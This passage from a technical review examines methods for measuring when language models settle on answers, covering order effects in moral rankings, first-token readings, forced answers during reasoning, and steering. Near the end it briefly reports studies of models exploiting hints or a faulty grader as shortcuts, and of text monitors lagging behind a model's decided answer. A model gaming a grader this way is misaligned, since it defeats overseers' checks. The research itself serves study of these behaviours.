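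### Swapping the two situations

A model's judgment of which of two acts is worse shouldn't depend on which comes first, and swapping the order tests whether it does. In an invented example, a model gives option X a probability of 0.85 when X is first and 0.25 when X is second. The model looks committed in both orders, with a p_max of 0.85 for X and then 0.75 for the other option. But X averages only 0.55 across the two orders, and moving it to second lowers its probability by 0.60, so much of the apparent commitment is to whichever option comes first.

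In the experiment by Wasson and colleagues, swapping the situations changed the ranking, or the circular triples that prevented one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Some changes were small. At the most severe level, GPT-5.2's ranking changed only in the order of authority and sanctity, which were adjacent.

Other changes nearly reversed the ranking. At the same level, Grok's ranking from worst to least bad was liberty, physical care, fairness, sanctity, emotional care, authority, loyalty. After the situations swapped numbers, it was loyalty, emotional care, authority, sanctity, fairness, physical care, liberty. In 20 of the 21 pairs, Grok favoured the same number both times, so its choice of situation reversed. Grok passed the 0.9 test only in the second set, where all 21 choices had a p_max of at least 0.9, even though 20 of them depended on the order of the situations. Llama 4 and Gemini also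 favoured the same number in 20 of 21 pairs at the fifth level, though neither passed the 0.9 test there.

A position habit can pass all three tests. If the researcher always lists the principles in the same sequence, a model that always gives "1" a probability of 0.99 will produce a perfect ranking that matches the researcher's sequence. Transitive choices are therefore necessary but, as Wasson and colleagues note, not sufficient for a model to be weighing moral values.

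### What averaging hides and what it recovers

Researchers often average a model's answers over several forms of a question before interpreting them. When Wasson and colleagues averaged the 12 probabilities for each pair, every model except Llama 4 passed both the weak utility test and the mixture test. These four models all ranked physical care first and loyalty last. Gemini passed the mixture test with the averaged probabilities, although it had failed on every individual set. No model passed the 0.9 test with the averaged probabilities.

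For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking from any individual set. The article's main text says the same of GPT-5.2, but its detailed results show that GPT-5.2 gave the averaged ranking at the fourth severity level, in both orders.

Wasson and colleagues call the averaged ranking an artifact, and arithmetic explains part of it. Averaging cancels opposite position effects and moves the probabilities towards 0.5, where the mixture conditions are easy to meet. If every probability is 0.5, the left side of the inequality is 0.5, well below the limit of 1. Sets that fail the mixture test can therefore have an average that passes, while sets that all pass always have an average that passes.

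But the averaged ranking may still contain information about the situations. The descriptions came with people's ratings of how wrong each violation was. Averaged over the six levels, those ratings put the principles in the order physical care, sanctity, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty. The averaged ranking of GPT-5.2 and Gemini is the same except that emotional care and liberty are swapped. Averaging may have cancelled much of the position effect and left a weaker signal of how bad the situations were. That signal wouldn't show that the models were committed to their individual choices. It may not reflect a ranking of principles either, because people rated the physical-care violation worse than the loyalty violation at every level.

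### Position effects as a sign of indifference

*Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of preferences in language models, defends averaging over the two orders. It argues that models forced to choose express indifference by always picking the same letter. GPT-4o answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever was listed as A. It took the money in both orders when the sum was raised to $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was lowered to $1,000. Averaging turns the two "A" answers into a 50:50 split, and rankings fitted to averaged choices predicted other choices much better.

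Evidence from moral dilemmas partly supports this account. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, collected 1.35 million answers from ten models to questions about 20 dilemmas. Separate ratings of the two courses of action measured how strongly each model favoured one of them. Position and answer words influenced the answers most when the model was nearly indifferent, and this influence weakened when the model clearly favoured one course.

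If this account is right, a high p_max can indicate a weak preference, the opposite of the usual interpretation. A model that always answers "A" has a p_max near 1 even where its preference between the options is weakest.

An indifferent model might also be expected to decline to choose when given that option. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models deciding which patient should receive a kidney could flip a coin instead, but they did so very rarely and significantly less often than people. This is some evidence against the indifference account, although post-training may discourage models from declining to choose even when they have no preference.

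Averaging over orders also leaves other biases in place. Huang separated the effects of position and answer word from a bias towards affirmative verdicts, whatever word or label expresses them. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had the largest affirmative bias in the study, 0.42, although it seemed nearly unbiased (−0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1) when Huang reversed the question to ask whether the model opposed an action instead of whether it approved.

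Some circular choices may also arise because a model draws on several rankings rather than one. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, sampled choices from seven open models on topics that included whom a runaway car should hit. Circular choices persisted even with the same prompt and order, and a mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. This is compatible with the low pass rate on the mixture test, because Wasson and colleagues required a mixture to reproduce every probability almost exactly, while Chawla and colleagues only compared how well a mixture and a single ranking predicted choices.

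In other domains, a single ranking can predict a model's choices well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings to choices made by seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, and these rankings predicted 94% of the models' other choices about religions, animals, countries and policies.

### Whether the first token matches the written answer

A first-token probability is evidence of a model's answer only if the model would go on to write that answer. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested this on six chat models by comparing the letter with the highest first-token probability to the option chosen in the written reply. On opinion questions, the two differed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. On MMLU, the rates were 51.4% and 13.2%. The smallest model's MMLU accuracy was 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by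 its first tokens.

Many replies began with a phrase such as "Sure" or refused to answer. The prompt could also distort the first-token reading. When it included a sample question with the answer C, the first-token method selected C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, while the model's written answers varied more.

Refusals are a particular problem for moral questions. The smallest Llama 2 model refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" section, but the first-token method still produced an answer to each. Rescaling the probabilities so that those of the permitted answers sum to one discards the probability of a refusal, so a model that is about to refuse can seem to have a strong preference.

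This problem hardly affects the results of Wasson and colleagues. Before rescaling, "1" and "2" together received an average of at least 98% of the probability in every model, so the results easily pass the option-mass check that Guo and colleagues propose. Gemini sometimes gave probability to replies such as "Both" or "Neither", but never more than 0.074%.

The mismatch rates from 2024 are a poor guide to other models. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that the first-token reading matched the generated answer about 99% of the time for two versions of the open model OLMo 2, the base model and one trained further on example answers.

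Even when the first token is a permitted letter, it can be the start of a sentence rather than the model's answer. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) give the example "A possible answer could be C", where the first token is A but the answer is C. They began each reply with a phrase ending "my answer is:", which raised the average accuracy of each of the eight models they tested by between 1.8 and 25.9 percentage points. On a set of moral choices, however, the phrase raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 87.0% to 93.2% but lowered that of Gemma 7B from 77.5% to 64.3%.

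Written answers also tend to change less than first-token answers when the prompt changes. *Look at the Text* (2024) found this, although the difference largely disappeared in the one model whose first tokens matched its text. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting survey answers from open models. The researchers presented the options as full text or letters, in the original or reversed order, and measured agreement between the resulting answers on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement was 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.76 when the model answered freely and then classified its own reply. It was 0.74 when the model had to write one of the permitted options in a fixed format, so the improvement didn't require a long answer.

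Some of the order effects that Wasson and colleagues found may therefore come from reading the first token and might be smaller in written answers. Huang found that written moral judgements can be fairly consistent. When models answered the dilemmas in free text, 97.5% of replies clearly took a side, and the typical correlation with the models' separate ratings was 0.87.

### Choices made before any reasoning

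Wasson and colleagues also caution that they measured probabilities before any reasoning, and that a model might choose differently if it could deliberate. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, compared written verdicts from five models with reasoning turned on and with it off or at a minimum. Across 100 moral scenarios, the majority verdict changed in 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and in 9% for Qwen3.5-397B. Claude averaged 33 tokens of reasoning per answer and Qwen averaged 2,639, so Claude's low rate is weak evidence of what longer reasoning would do.

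Reasoning can also reduce one bias without removing another. In Huang's study, maximum reasoning cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's bias towards the answer printed last from 0.13 to 0.02, but its bias towards a particular answer word remained.

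## Yes-or-no answers that settle before they are written

A probability taken at one position shows what a model favours there but not whether that preference will last, so researchers have to track the preference as the model writes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this for yes-or-no questions in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* and define exactly when an answer settles.

### From wordings to a single number

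In their experiments, the model must end its response with a line such as "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". At every earlier position, Zhang and colleagues calculate how probable each ending would be as the next piece of text. The probability of an ending y is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

S(y) = Σ_t log p(y_t | text so far, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

An answer may have several acceptable wordings. The score for "yes" adds up the probabilities of all its wordings and takes the logarithm of the total:

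S(yes) = log Σ exp S(y), summed over the wordings of "yes"

The score for "no" works in the same way, and the difference between the two is the log-odds:

d = S(yes) − S(no)

Suppose "Verdict: yes" has a probability of 0.03, "Verdict: Yes" 0.01, "Verdict: no" 0.004 and "Verdict: No" 0.001. The totals are 0.04 for yes and 0.005 for no, so d is ln 8, or 2.08. A positive d favours yes and a negative d favours no. The size of d gives the top option's probability, rescaled over the two answers:

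p_max = 1 / (1 + exp(−|d|))

This is 0.5 when d is 0, 0.881 when |d| is 2, and 0.993 when |d| is 5.

In the example, the remaining 0.955 of the probability is on other text, such as the next line of working. So d compares two endings that the model is unlikely to write yet. All four endings begin with "Verdict:", and the probability of that shared opening cancels out in the subtraction. The result is the same as if someone had cut the response short, written "Verdict:" and compared the probabilities of the possible next words. This kind of measurement is called a forced answer.

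### Onset, commitment time and lead

The answer onset is the first token at which a simple program can read the answer from the response. The commitment time is the earliest position before the onset that meets three conditions:

- d favours the answer that the model eventually gives.
- |d| is at least a set threshold, which is 2 in the main experiment.
- d doesn't change sign between that position and the onset.

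The lead is the number of tokens from the commitment time to the onset. In this invented response, the model writes "yes" at token 11:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0.4 | 2.6 | 2.9 | −1.2 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| Probability of yes | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The eventual answer has a probability above 0.9 at tokens 2 and 3, but the preference reverses at token 4, so neither token is the commitment time. The commitment time is token 7, which gives a lead of four tokens. The dip in |d| to 1.6 at token 8 doesn't matter, because |d| has to reach the threshold only at the commitment time.

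### Why identical reruns prove nothing

Under greedy decoding, a model that restarts partway through its response writes the same remaining text again, rounding aside. The simpler test of cutting the response at some point, letting the model finish it again and checking whether the answer stays the same therefore can't show whether the answer had settled by that point. In the invented response, a rerun from token 4 would end in "yes", although d favoured "no" there.

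Reruns are more informative if the model samples its tokens. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) sampled many continuations from each token of GPT-3.5's responses and recorded the final answers. On one question, continuations sampled before token 34 most often ended in the correct answer, Robin Tunney, but at token 34 the answers suddenly shifted to Mia Sara.

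Before a model has added up some numbers, d measures its current guess, whereas a sampled rerun lets it finish the addition. If the addition is easy, reruns started as early as the first token may all end in the same answer, even while d favours the other one.

### The main experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct using greedy decoding. Three of the four conditions asked whether the sum of four numbers was even. In the first, standard condition, the model filled in five lines: the sum of the first two numbers, the sum of the other two, the total, whether the total was even or odd, and the verdict. The second condition changed the prompt's wording and the line labels, and the third replaced "yes" and "no" with "affirmative" and "negative". The fourth asked whether the first two numbers had a larger sum than the other two.

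They later repeated the experiment with stricter templates, designed so that a program could read every answer. The leads were still positive but much shorter.

| Condition | Responses | Mean onset (token) | Mean lead | Mean lead, stricter templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd, standard | 96 | 43.1 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| Even or odd, new prompt | 96 | 53.8 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Even or odd, new answer words | 96 | 41.3 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
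| Comparison of sums | 64 | 36.6 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

In the main experiment, d settled before the onset in every even-or-odd response and in 62 of the 64 comparisons. When the threshold for |d| was raised to 8 (a probability of 0.9997), mean leads still ranged from 13.7 to 20.8 tokens. d also settled before the onset in Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B, as it did in Qwen3-4B.

Answers that settled early could still be wrong. The model answered every even-or-odd question correctly but got ten comparisons wrong. In eight of those ten, d settled on the wrong answer an average of 18.6 tokens before the onset, so d tracks the answer the model will write, whether or not it is correct.

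The sign of d changed an average of 5.5 times before the eight wrong answers and 0.7 times before the right ones. Just before the model answered, |d| averaged 6.2 when it was wrong and 13.8 when it was right. Both averages correspond to a p_max above 0.99, so the sign changes may have been a clearer warning of an error than the final probability, though eight wrong answers are too few to establish this.

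### What the model had already written

The even-or-odd answers usually settled later than the mean leads suggest, since the median leads were only 9 or 10 tokens. In the standard template, the total is followed by a line break, the line that says "even" or "odd", and the verdict, which together take about eight to ten tokens, depending on how the model splits the words. So in a typical response, d settled at about the time the model wrote the total, whose last digit decides the answer. In the condition with a new prompt, the line labels are longer, so ten tokens before the onset is about where the model writes "even" or "odd".

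The stricter templates suggest that the model decides later still. A lead of 3.5 tokens is about the length of "Verdict: yes", so if those templates kept the same final lines, the model had usually written "even" or "odd" before d settled.

Some responses had much longer leads, which raised the means. But a long lead can result from a lucky first guess. Suppose d favours "yes" at the start of every response, whatever the numbers are, and switches to "no" only when the model writes an odd total. If the total is even, d never changes sign, so the whole response counts as lead. If a fifth of responses had a lead of 43 tokens and the rest had 10, the mean would be 16.6 and the median 10, close to the reported values.

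Other results confirm that early values of d were unreliable on these questions, since a high probability at the start barely predicted whether the answer would stay the same. The commitment time is known only in hindsight, so Zhang and colleagues also tested a simple rule that could run live. It stopped when |d| reached 2 and d had the same sign at the latest positions, up to three of them. In the standard condition, it stopped 42.9 tokens before the onset on average, usually before the model had written anything. The favoured answer already had a probability of at least 0.88, but it matched the eventual answer only 52% of the time. The results for the other two even-or-odd conditions were 52% and 51%.

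The same rule predicted 95% of the eventual answers to the comparisons, also stopping within about a token of the start. Unless nearly all these questions had the same answer, the model was already leaning towards one side based on the numbers in the question, before it wrote either sum. This is plausible because the sizes of the numbers often show which sum is larger, while changing a single last digit can change whether a total is even.

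Research on arithmetic also suggests that models do much of the calculation as they write. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, used probes to study when models form their answers to multi-step problems. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, reports that the 2024 study's probes identified an intermediate result 51% of the time before the chain of thought, and the final answer 18% of the time. Within the chain of thought, the figures were 95% to 100%.

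A live rule can work better if it accounts for how far the response has progressed. On the stricter templates, Zhang and colleagues fitted such rules to some of the responses and tested them on others. The rules predicted 90% to 100% of the answers, on average 6 to 18 tokens before the onset. But they made no prediction until the response was at least 35% to 75% complete, depending on the condition, so the model had often already written part of the working.

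These tests also suggest that d can change sign after reaching an even higher value. With the new prompt, the fitted rule required |d| to be at least 5 (a probability of 0.993), stopped 7.1 tokens before the onset and was right on all 29 test responses. Yet with a lower threshold of 2, the average lead across all 96 responses was shorter, at 4.7 tokens. Unless the test responses were unusual, d must sometimes have reached 5 in favour of the eventual answer, changed sign and then changed back.

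The choice of wordings also affects d. Zhang and colleagues recalculated d from only the answer words instead of the whole final line. The two versions were almost perfectly correlated, but they indicated different answers at 11% of the positions checked with the new prompt and 8% with the new answer words.

### Moving d without changing the answer

Even if d settles early, the activations that predict it may not produce the verdict. To test whether they do, Zhang and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted d from the activations. They then steered the model by pushing its activations, as it ran, in the direction that should raise or lower d.

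The strongest push moved d in the intended direction at 68% of positions, but by an average of 0.115. Before the push, |d| averaged about 2.58, so a change of that size would lower p_max from 0.930 to 0.922. The favoured answer changed at 1.6% of positions. In a small test where the model went on to finish its response, no verdict changed.

These results provide no evidence that d causes the decision, but they don't rule out a causal role for the activations behind it. The push was usually too weak to reverse d, so it was unlikely to reverse the verdict. The model can also use the total and the word "even" or "odd" it has already written, and pushing the activations at one position doesn't change that text.

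Activations that predict d well may have little influence on it. Each layer's attention is divided into parallel parts called heads, and the output of some heads predicted d with a correlation of up to 0.97. But pushing the heads that predicted d best moved it by an average of 0.026, while an equally strong push to randomly chosen heads moved it by 0.070. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical questions, notes that researchers in several domains have found similar gaps between what can be read from activations and what can be changed by steering them.

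A test by Merin shows that information can be present at a position without the model using it there. Qwen2.5-7B had to name the capital of a given city's country without naming the country. From layer 12 onwards, the activations at the last token of the prompt identified the country with 92% to 100% accuracy. Replacing them with activations from a prompt about a city in another country did not affect the answer at any layer tested up to layer 20. The same replacement at the city's token, in layers 4 to 12, changed the answer to the other country's capital in 82% to 84% of prompts.

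Activations may also reflect the next word rather than the final answer. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before the model named one candidate in its reasoning, they replaced its activations with those from just before it named another. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases. They also trained a probe to predict the final answer. Sixteen tokens before the model first wrote that answer in its conclusion, the probe was right 18% of the time, which is about chance. One token before, it was right 86% of the time. On exam questions, however, a different probe could often identify Qwen3-8B's final answer before the model had mentioned any option.

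Other steering experiments have changed answers much more often. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied five models and found directions in their activations that predicted the answer to a two-choice question before the model wrote any reasoning. Pushing the activations along these directions often reversed the answer, and more often than equally strong pushes in unrelated directions. In a separate test on a reasoning model, few answers changed.

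However, Cox and colleagues applied the push at every token of the response, including those that stated the answer, so it may have made the other answer word more likely at the end rather than reversing an earlier decision. A clearer test would reverse d at the commitment time, stop the push before the verdict and check whether the verdict changes. Repeating this with equally strong pushes before the commitment time would show whether the answer becomes harder to change once d has settled.

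## When reasoning models settle on an answer

The yes-or-no experiments used short responses with fixed lines. Reasoning models write much longer chains of thought, often hundreds or thousands of tokens, in which they may propose an answer, question it and check it several times. To find out when the answer settles, researchers cut the reasoning short at many points and make the model answer at each one. Lanham and colleagues used this method in 2023 to test whether models depend on their written reasoning, and several groups used it in 2026 to look for the point at which a model decides.

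### A forced answer after every sentence

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it on two sets of competition mathematics problems (MATH-500 and AIME 2025), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). The procedure has four steps:

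1. Keep the question and the reasoning up to the end of sentence i.
2. Add the marker that ends the reasoning, followed by the words "Therefore, the final answer is".
3. Let the model write an answer with greedy decoding.
4. Record the top-token probability at the start of that answer, p_i, as a proxy for commitment.

The probability with no reasoning is p_0, and with all n sentences it is p_n. The threshold is halfway between them:

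τ = p_0 + (p_n − p_0) / 2

Each sentence falls into one of three stages. If p_i is at or below the threshold τ, the model has no guess. If p_i is above τ, the model has a passing guess when the forced answer differs from its final answer, and its final guess when the two match. The commitment boundary is the sentence where p rises most from the previous sentence.

In this invented example, τ is 0.58 and the boundary is sentence 4:

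| After sentence | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 12 | 12 | 36 | 36 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| p | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Rise | | 0.05 | 0.45 | −0.30 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Stage | none | none | passing | none | final | final | final |

The definition of the boundary doesn't mention the answer. If p had reached 0.80 after sentence 2, the largest rise would have been 0.55, and the boundary would have fallen on a passing guess of 36. The appendix instead describes p as the probability of the first token of the final answer. That version avoids the problem but could rarely detect a passing guess, because p would usually be low while another answer led.

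### How sharp the boundary is

For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, most values of p were close to either the level with no reasoning or the level with the full reasoning. Across 3,119 chains of thought, the largest rise was a median of 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, depending on the task, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

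Any rising series has a largest rise, so finding a boundary in every chain of thought doesn't show that the model settles suddenly. The ratio of 4.6 is better evidence, although softmax can exaggerate it. Suppose each sentence adds the same amount of evidence, and the log-odds of the answer go from −6 to −2, 2 and 6. The probability then goes from 0.002 to 0.119, 0.881 and 0.998, so the middle rise is 6.5 times each of the others. But with smaller steps, such as 1 per sentence, the largest rise would be at most about 1.3 times the second largest. A ratio of 4.6 therefore suggests that the change usually takes only a few sentences, though not always just one.

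The choice of examples also favours a sharp boundary. Scalena and colleagues dropped every chain of thought where the model was already right without reasoning, or where the probability of the correct answer rose by less than 0.5 in total, so the results describe cases in which reasoning made a large difference. As stated, these filters also exclude nearly all chains that end in a wrong answer, since the correct answer must finish with a probability of at least 0.5.

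They also dropped chains where a forced answer began with the same token as a different final answer. For example, 420 and 49 share a first token when the tokenizer treats the 4 as a separate token. This removed about 9% of chains overall, but 57% of gemma's on AIME 2025.

Where the boundary falls depends on how much the model writes afterwards. If a model settles after 200 tokens, the boundary is at 50% if it writes 200 more and at 17% if it writes 1,000 more. Gemma's low percentages could therefore reflect long checking rather than an early decision.

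### Damaging the text before and after the boundary

To test whether the text on each side of the boundary affects the answer, Scalena and colleagues changed some numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME 2025 by up to 5 in either direction, then forced the model to answer again. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same.

| Numbers changed | Before the boundary | After the boundary |
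|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The text before the boundary clearly matters more, but the two conditions differ in more than where the damage was. When the researchers damaged the earlier text, they also deleted everything after the boundary, which might have repeated the correct figures. When they damaged the later text, they left the earlier text intact, including the working that had been enough to produce the answer. A fairer comparison would keep the whole text in both conditions and change the same number of figures.

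The text after the boundary also affects the answer. Changing half of its numbers changed 28% of the answers, even though the model still had all the working up to the boundary.

A check can also matter without changing the probability. If a model correctly checks a right answer, p stays the same, but the same check might have lowered p if the answer had been wrong. Cutting off the text after the boundary shows that the model didn't need that text to give this answer, but it doesn't rule out that the text could have changed a wrong answer.

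### What a forced answer measures

A forced answer shows what a model would answer if stopped, but the model may not have finished deliberating. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that the added words themselves push the model to commit. In *OS-Pruner* (2026), a study of how to shorten reasoning, researchers ended the reasoning very early but let the models write freely in the answer section. Without that push, some models continued reasoning there. In one case, when the researchers ended the reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had only recalled how to multiply polynomials and had not yet worked out the product.

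*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) distinguishes "commitment", the probability that an answer forced now is correct, from "verdict", the probability that the final answer will be correct if the model continues. It calls the expected change in commitment at each step "drift", which is positive when more reasoning should improve the current answer and negative when it should make it worse. If commitment is 0.3 and verdict is 0.8, an answer forced now would probably be wrong, but the final answer would probably be correct. By these definitions, the difference of 0.5 is the total drift still expected.

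Forced answers can get worse while the model is making normal progress. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) gave 100 addition problems to two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, one taken after supervised training and one after all post-training. They got 99% and 98% right without any reasoning, 17% to 22% when forced to answer two-thirds of the way through a chain of thought, and 89% to 96% with the complete reasoning. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that the models had lost the answer, because the interrupted text often contains a partial sum or the result for a single column, which can draw the model towards an intermediate number. In a related test with more checkpoints, Dalton found that the forced answer became reliably correct only late in the reasoning.

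*Drop the Act* (2026) places the commitment point at the first step where a forced answer is correct, and labels every later step "performative". On a sum, that point could come early, just before a long stretch of wrong forced answers.

A model may abandon an answer it could give without reasoning if it is shown reasoning that leads to a different one. Cox and colleagues replaced models' chains of thought with ellipses, and in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task this changed no more than 20% of the answers. But on a task about spotting anachronisms, where the models hardly needed reasoning to answer correctly, inserting incorrect reasoning instead changed more than half of every model's answers. Dalton found the same effect with ten sums that both versions of Olmo could do without reasoning. Given a chain of thought that led to a wrong total, the supervised version gave that total all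 ten times, and the fully trained version seven times.

Reasoning can also raise p_max without changing the answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that, on 67% of questions, a forecasting model forced to answer straight after the prompt gave the same answer that it gave most often after reasoning. Reasoning put more probability on the leading candidate on about two-thirds of questions, but improved performance by only 1.9 percentage points. When p_max rises partway through the text, the model may therefore be putting more probability on an answer that was already in the lead.

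### Easy questions, hard questions and different models

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) compared forced answers with two other ways of predicting a model's final choice. One was a probe trained on the model's activations, and the other was a text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the reasoning so far and reported which answer it indicated, if any. The experiments used DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly require recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, which mostly require several steps.

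On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers often predicted the final choice from the start, long before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved as the reasoning progressed. To compare these patterns, Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which two methods gained accuracy. A difference near zero means the two improved at about the same rate.

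| Model | Questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Part of the early gap on MMLU-Redux comes from the monitor's instructions, which let it reply that the text didn't yet indicate an answer. This made it less likely to solve the question itself. The gap therefore shows that the text hadn't yet indicated the model's choice, though a reader might still have guessed it by solving the question.

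Boppana and colleagues conclude that difficulty determines how early a model settles, while Scalena and colleagues say that the model family matters more. Differences between the two studies' samples explain much of the disagreement. The early settling in *Reasoning Theater* comes from questions that models can answer without reasoning. Scalena's team removed those questions when the answers were right, so difficulty varied less in their sample and could have less effect. Each study also contains some evidence for the other's explanation, since gpt-oss-20b's boundary moved by 25 percentage points between tasks and the GPQA-Diamond figures in the table above differ greatly between the two models.

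In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make a wider comparison. They tested four Qwen3 models, and GPT-OSS-20B at two levels of reasoning effort, forcing each model to answer after every sentence of its reasoning. The ranges below cover all six settings.

| Task | Forced answer never changed | Reasoning left after the last change, if any |
|---|---|---|
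| Multiple choice | 50–68% | 35–47% |
| Numerical problems | 8–31% | 25–51% |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% | 16–65% |
| Choosing a tool | 87–99% | 24–53% |

Whether the answer changed depended strongly on the task. When it changed, the timing of the last change varied at least as much between models as between tasks. Task difficulty may therefore largely determine whether a model needs to reason to reach an answer, and the model's own tendencies may determine how much it writes afterwards.

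Datta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of queries, but this average over all four tasks can mislead because the tasks differed widely. Counting brief changes, in which the answer switched and returned within a few sentences, the figure was about 2% for choosing a tool and 81% for numerical problems. There were about two brief changes per multiple-choice response and three per numerical response, so forcing the model to answer at a single point in its reasoning can capture an answer it holds only briefly.

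Difficulty also depends on the model. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, Boppana and colleagues could predict the largest model's MMLU answers early in its reasoning. Their probe for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, started near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the reasoning.

### Whether early certainty is a bad sign

A model may be certain early because it knows the answer, or because it has fixed on one without good grounds. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, tested whether reasoning is flawed more often when the model is certain early. They made the model answer several times at each of eleven evenly spaced points in its reasoning and recorded the share of answers that matched its final one. They calculated the rank correlation between this share and the position in the reasoning,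 and counted a correlation below 0.4 as premature confidence. A second language model checked the reasoning for flaws such as contradictions and unsupported conclusions.

On CommonsenseQA, 40.0% of the prematurely confident responses had a flaw, compared with 16.2% of the others. The gap was much smaller on GPQA (91.5% and 81.9%) and on a set of multi-step problems (66.1% and 63.3%). On law-school admission questions, about 94% of each group had a flaw, but the prematurely confident group had more flaws per response. The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the reasoning before it, as one would expect if the model had fixed its answer in advance.

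The rank correlation is a loose measure of early certainty because it depends on the order of the values, not their size. If the share of matching answers rises steadily from 0.90 to 1.00, the correlation is 1, so the response counts as gradual even though the model was nearly certain from the start. A sudden jump halfway through gives a correlation of about 0.87, so the sharp boundaries Scalena's team found would usually count as gradual too. An alternative measure that accounts for size put at least 87% of responses in the same groups.

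The contrast was larger on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. At a cut-off of 0.50, a small Qwen model's reasoning was flawed in 37.3% of the prematurely confident responses and 11.8% of the others. But in this test, Gai and colleagues compared the forced answers with the correct answer rather than the model's own answer. If a model never finds the solution, its line stays flat near zero and the correlation is low, so the response looks prematurely confident even if the model was never confident in any answer. Comparing only correct responses avoids this problem. Among those, the reasoning was flawed in 13.3% of the prematurely confident responses and 6.2% of the others. With 100 problems and one response to each, that would be at most 13 flawed responses in total.

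They also trained models to avoid premature confidence by rewarding responses whose forced answers became correct later in the text. On hard Countdown puzzles, accuracy rose from 19.1% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 61.1%. Some of this gain came from giving partial credit to responses that reached the right answer but ended on a wrong one. When they applied the new reward only to correct responses, accuracy still rose by 24 percentage points. This suggests that discouraging early answers can help a model learn to reason, at least on puzzles it can't solve immediately.

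Early certainty is a stronger warning when a shortcut is available. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models hints to the answer or trained them with a faulty grader, such as one that accepted any number divisible by 5. Responses that relied on the shortcut tended to have high confidence early in the reasoning. A score based on the entropy of the forced answer distinguished them from responses that did not use it, with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.90 on mathematics and 0.64 to 0.77 on code. Asking the model whether its answer would pass was much less reliable, with AUROCs between 0.14 and 0.57.

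*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined questions about images that Qwen2.5-VL-7B got wrong after reasoning. In 33.8% of these errors, the wrong option was already in the lead by the midpoint of the reasoning and stayed there. This shows that later reasoning often fails to correct an error. To tell whether settling early makes an error more likely, we would also need the same figure for right answers.

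### Uncertainty in the reasoning itself

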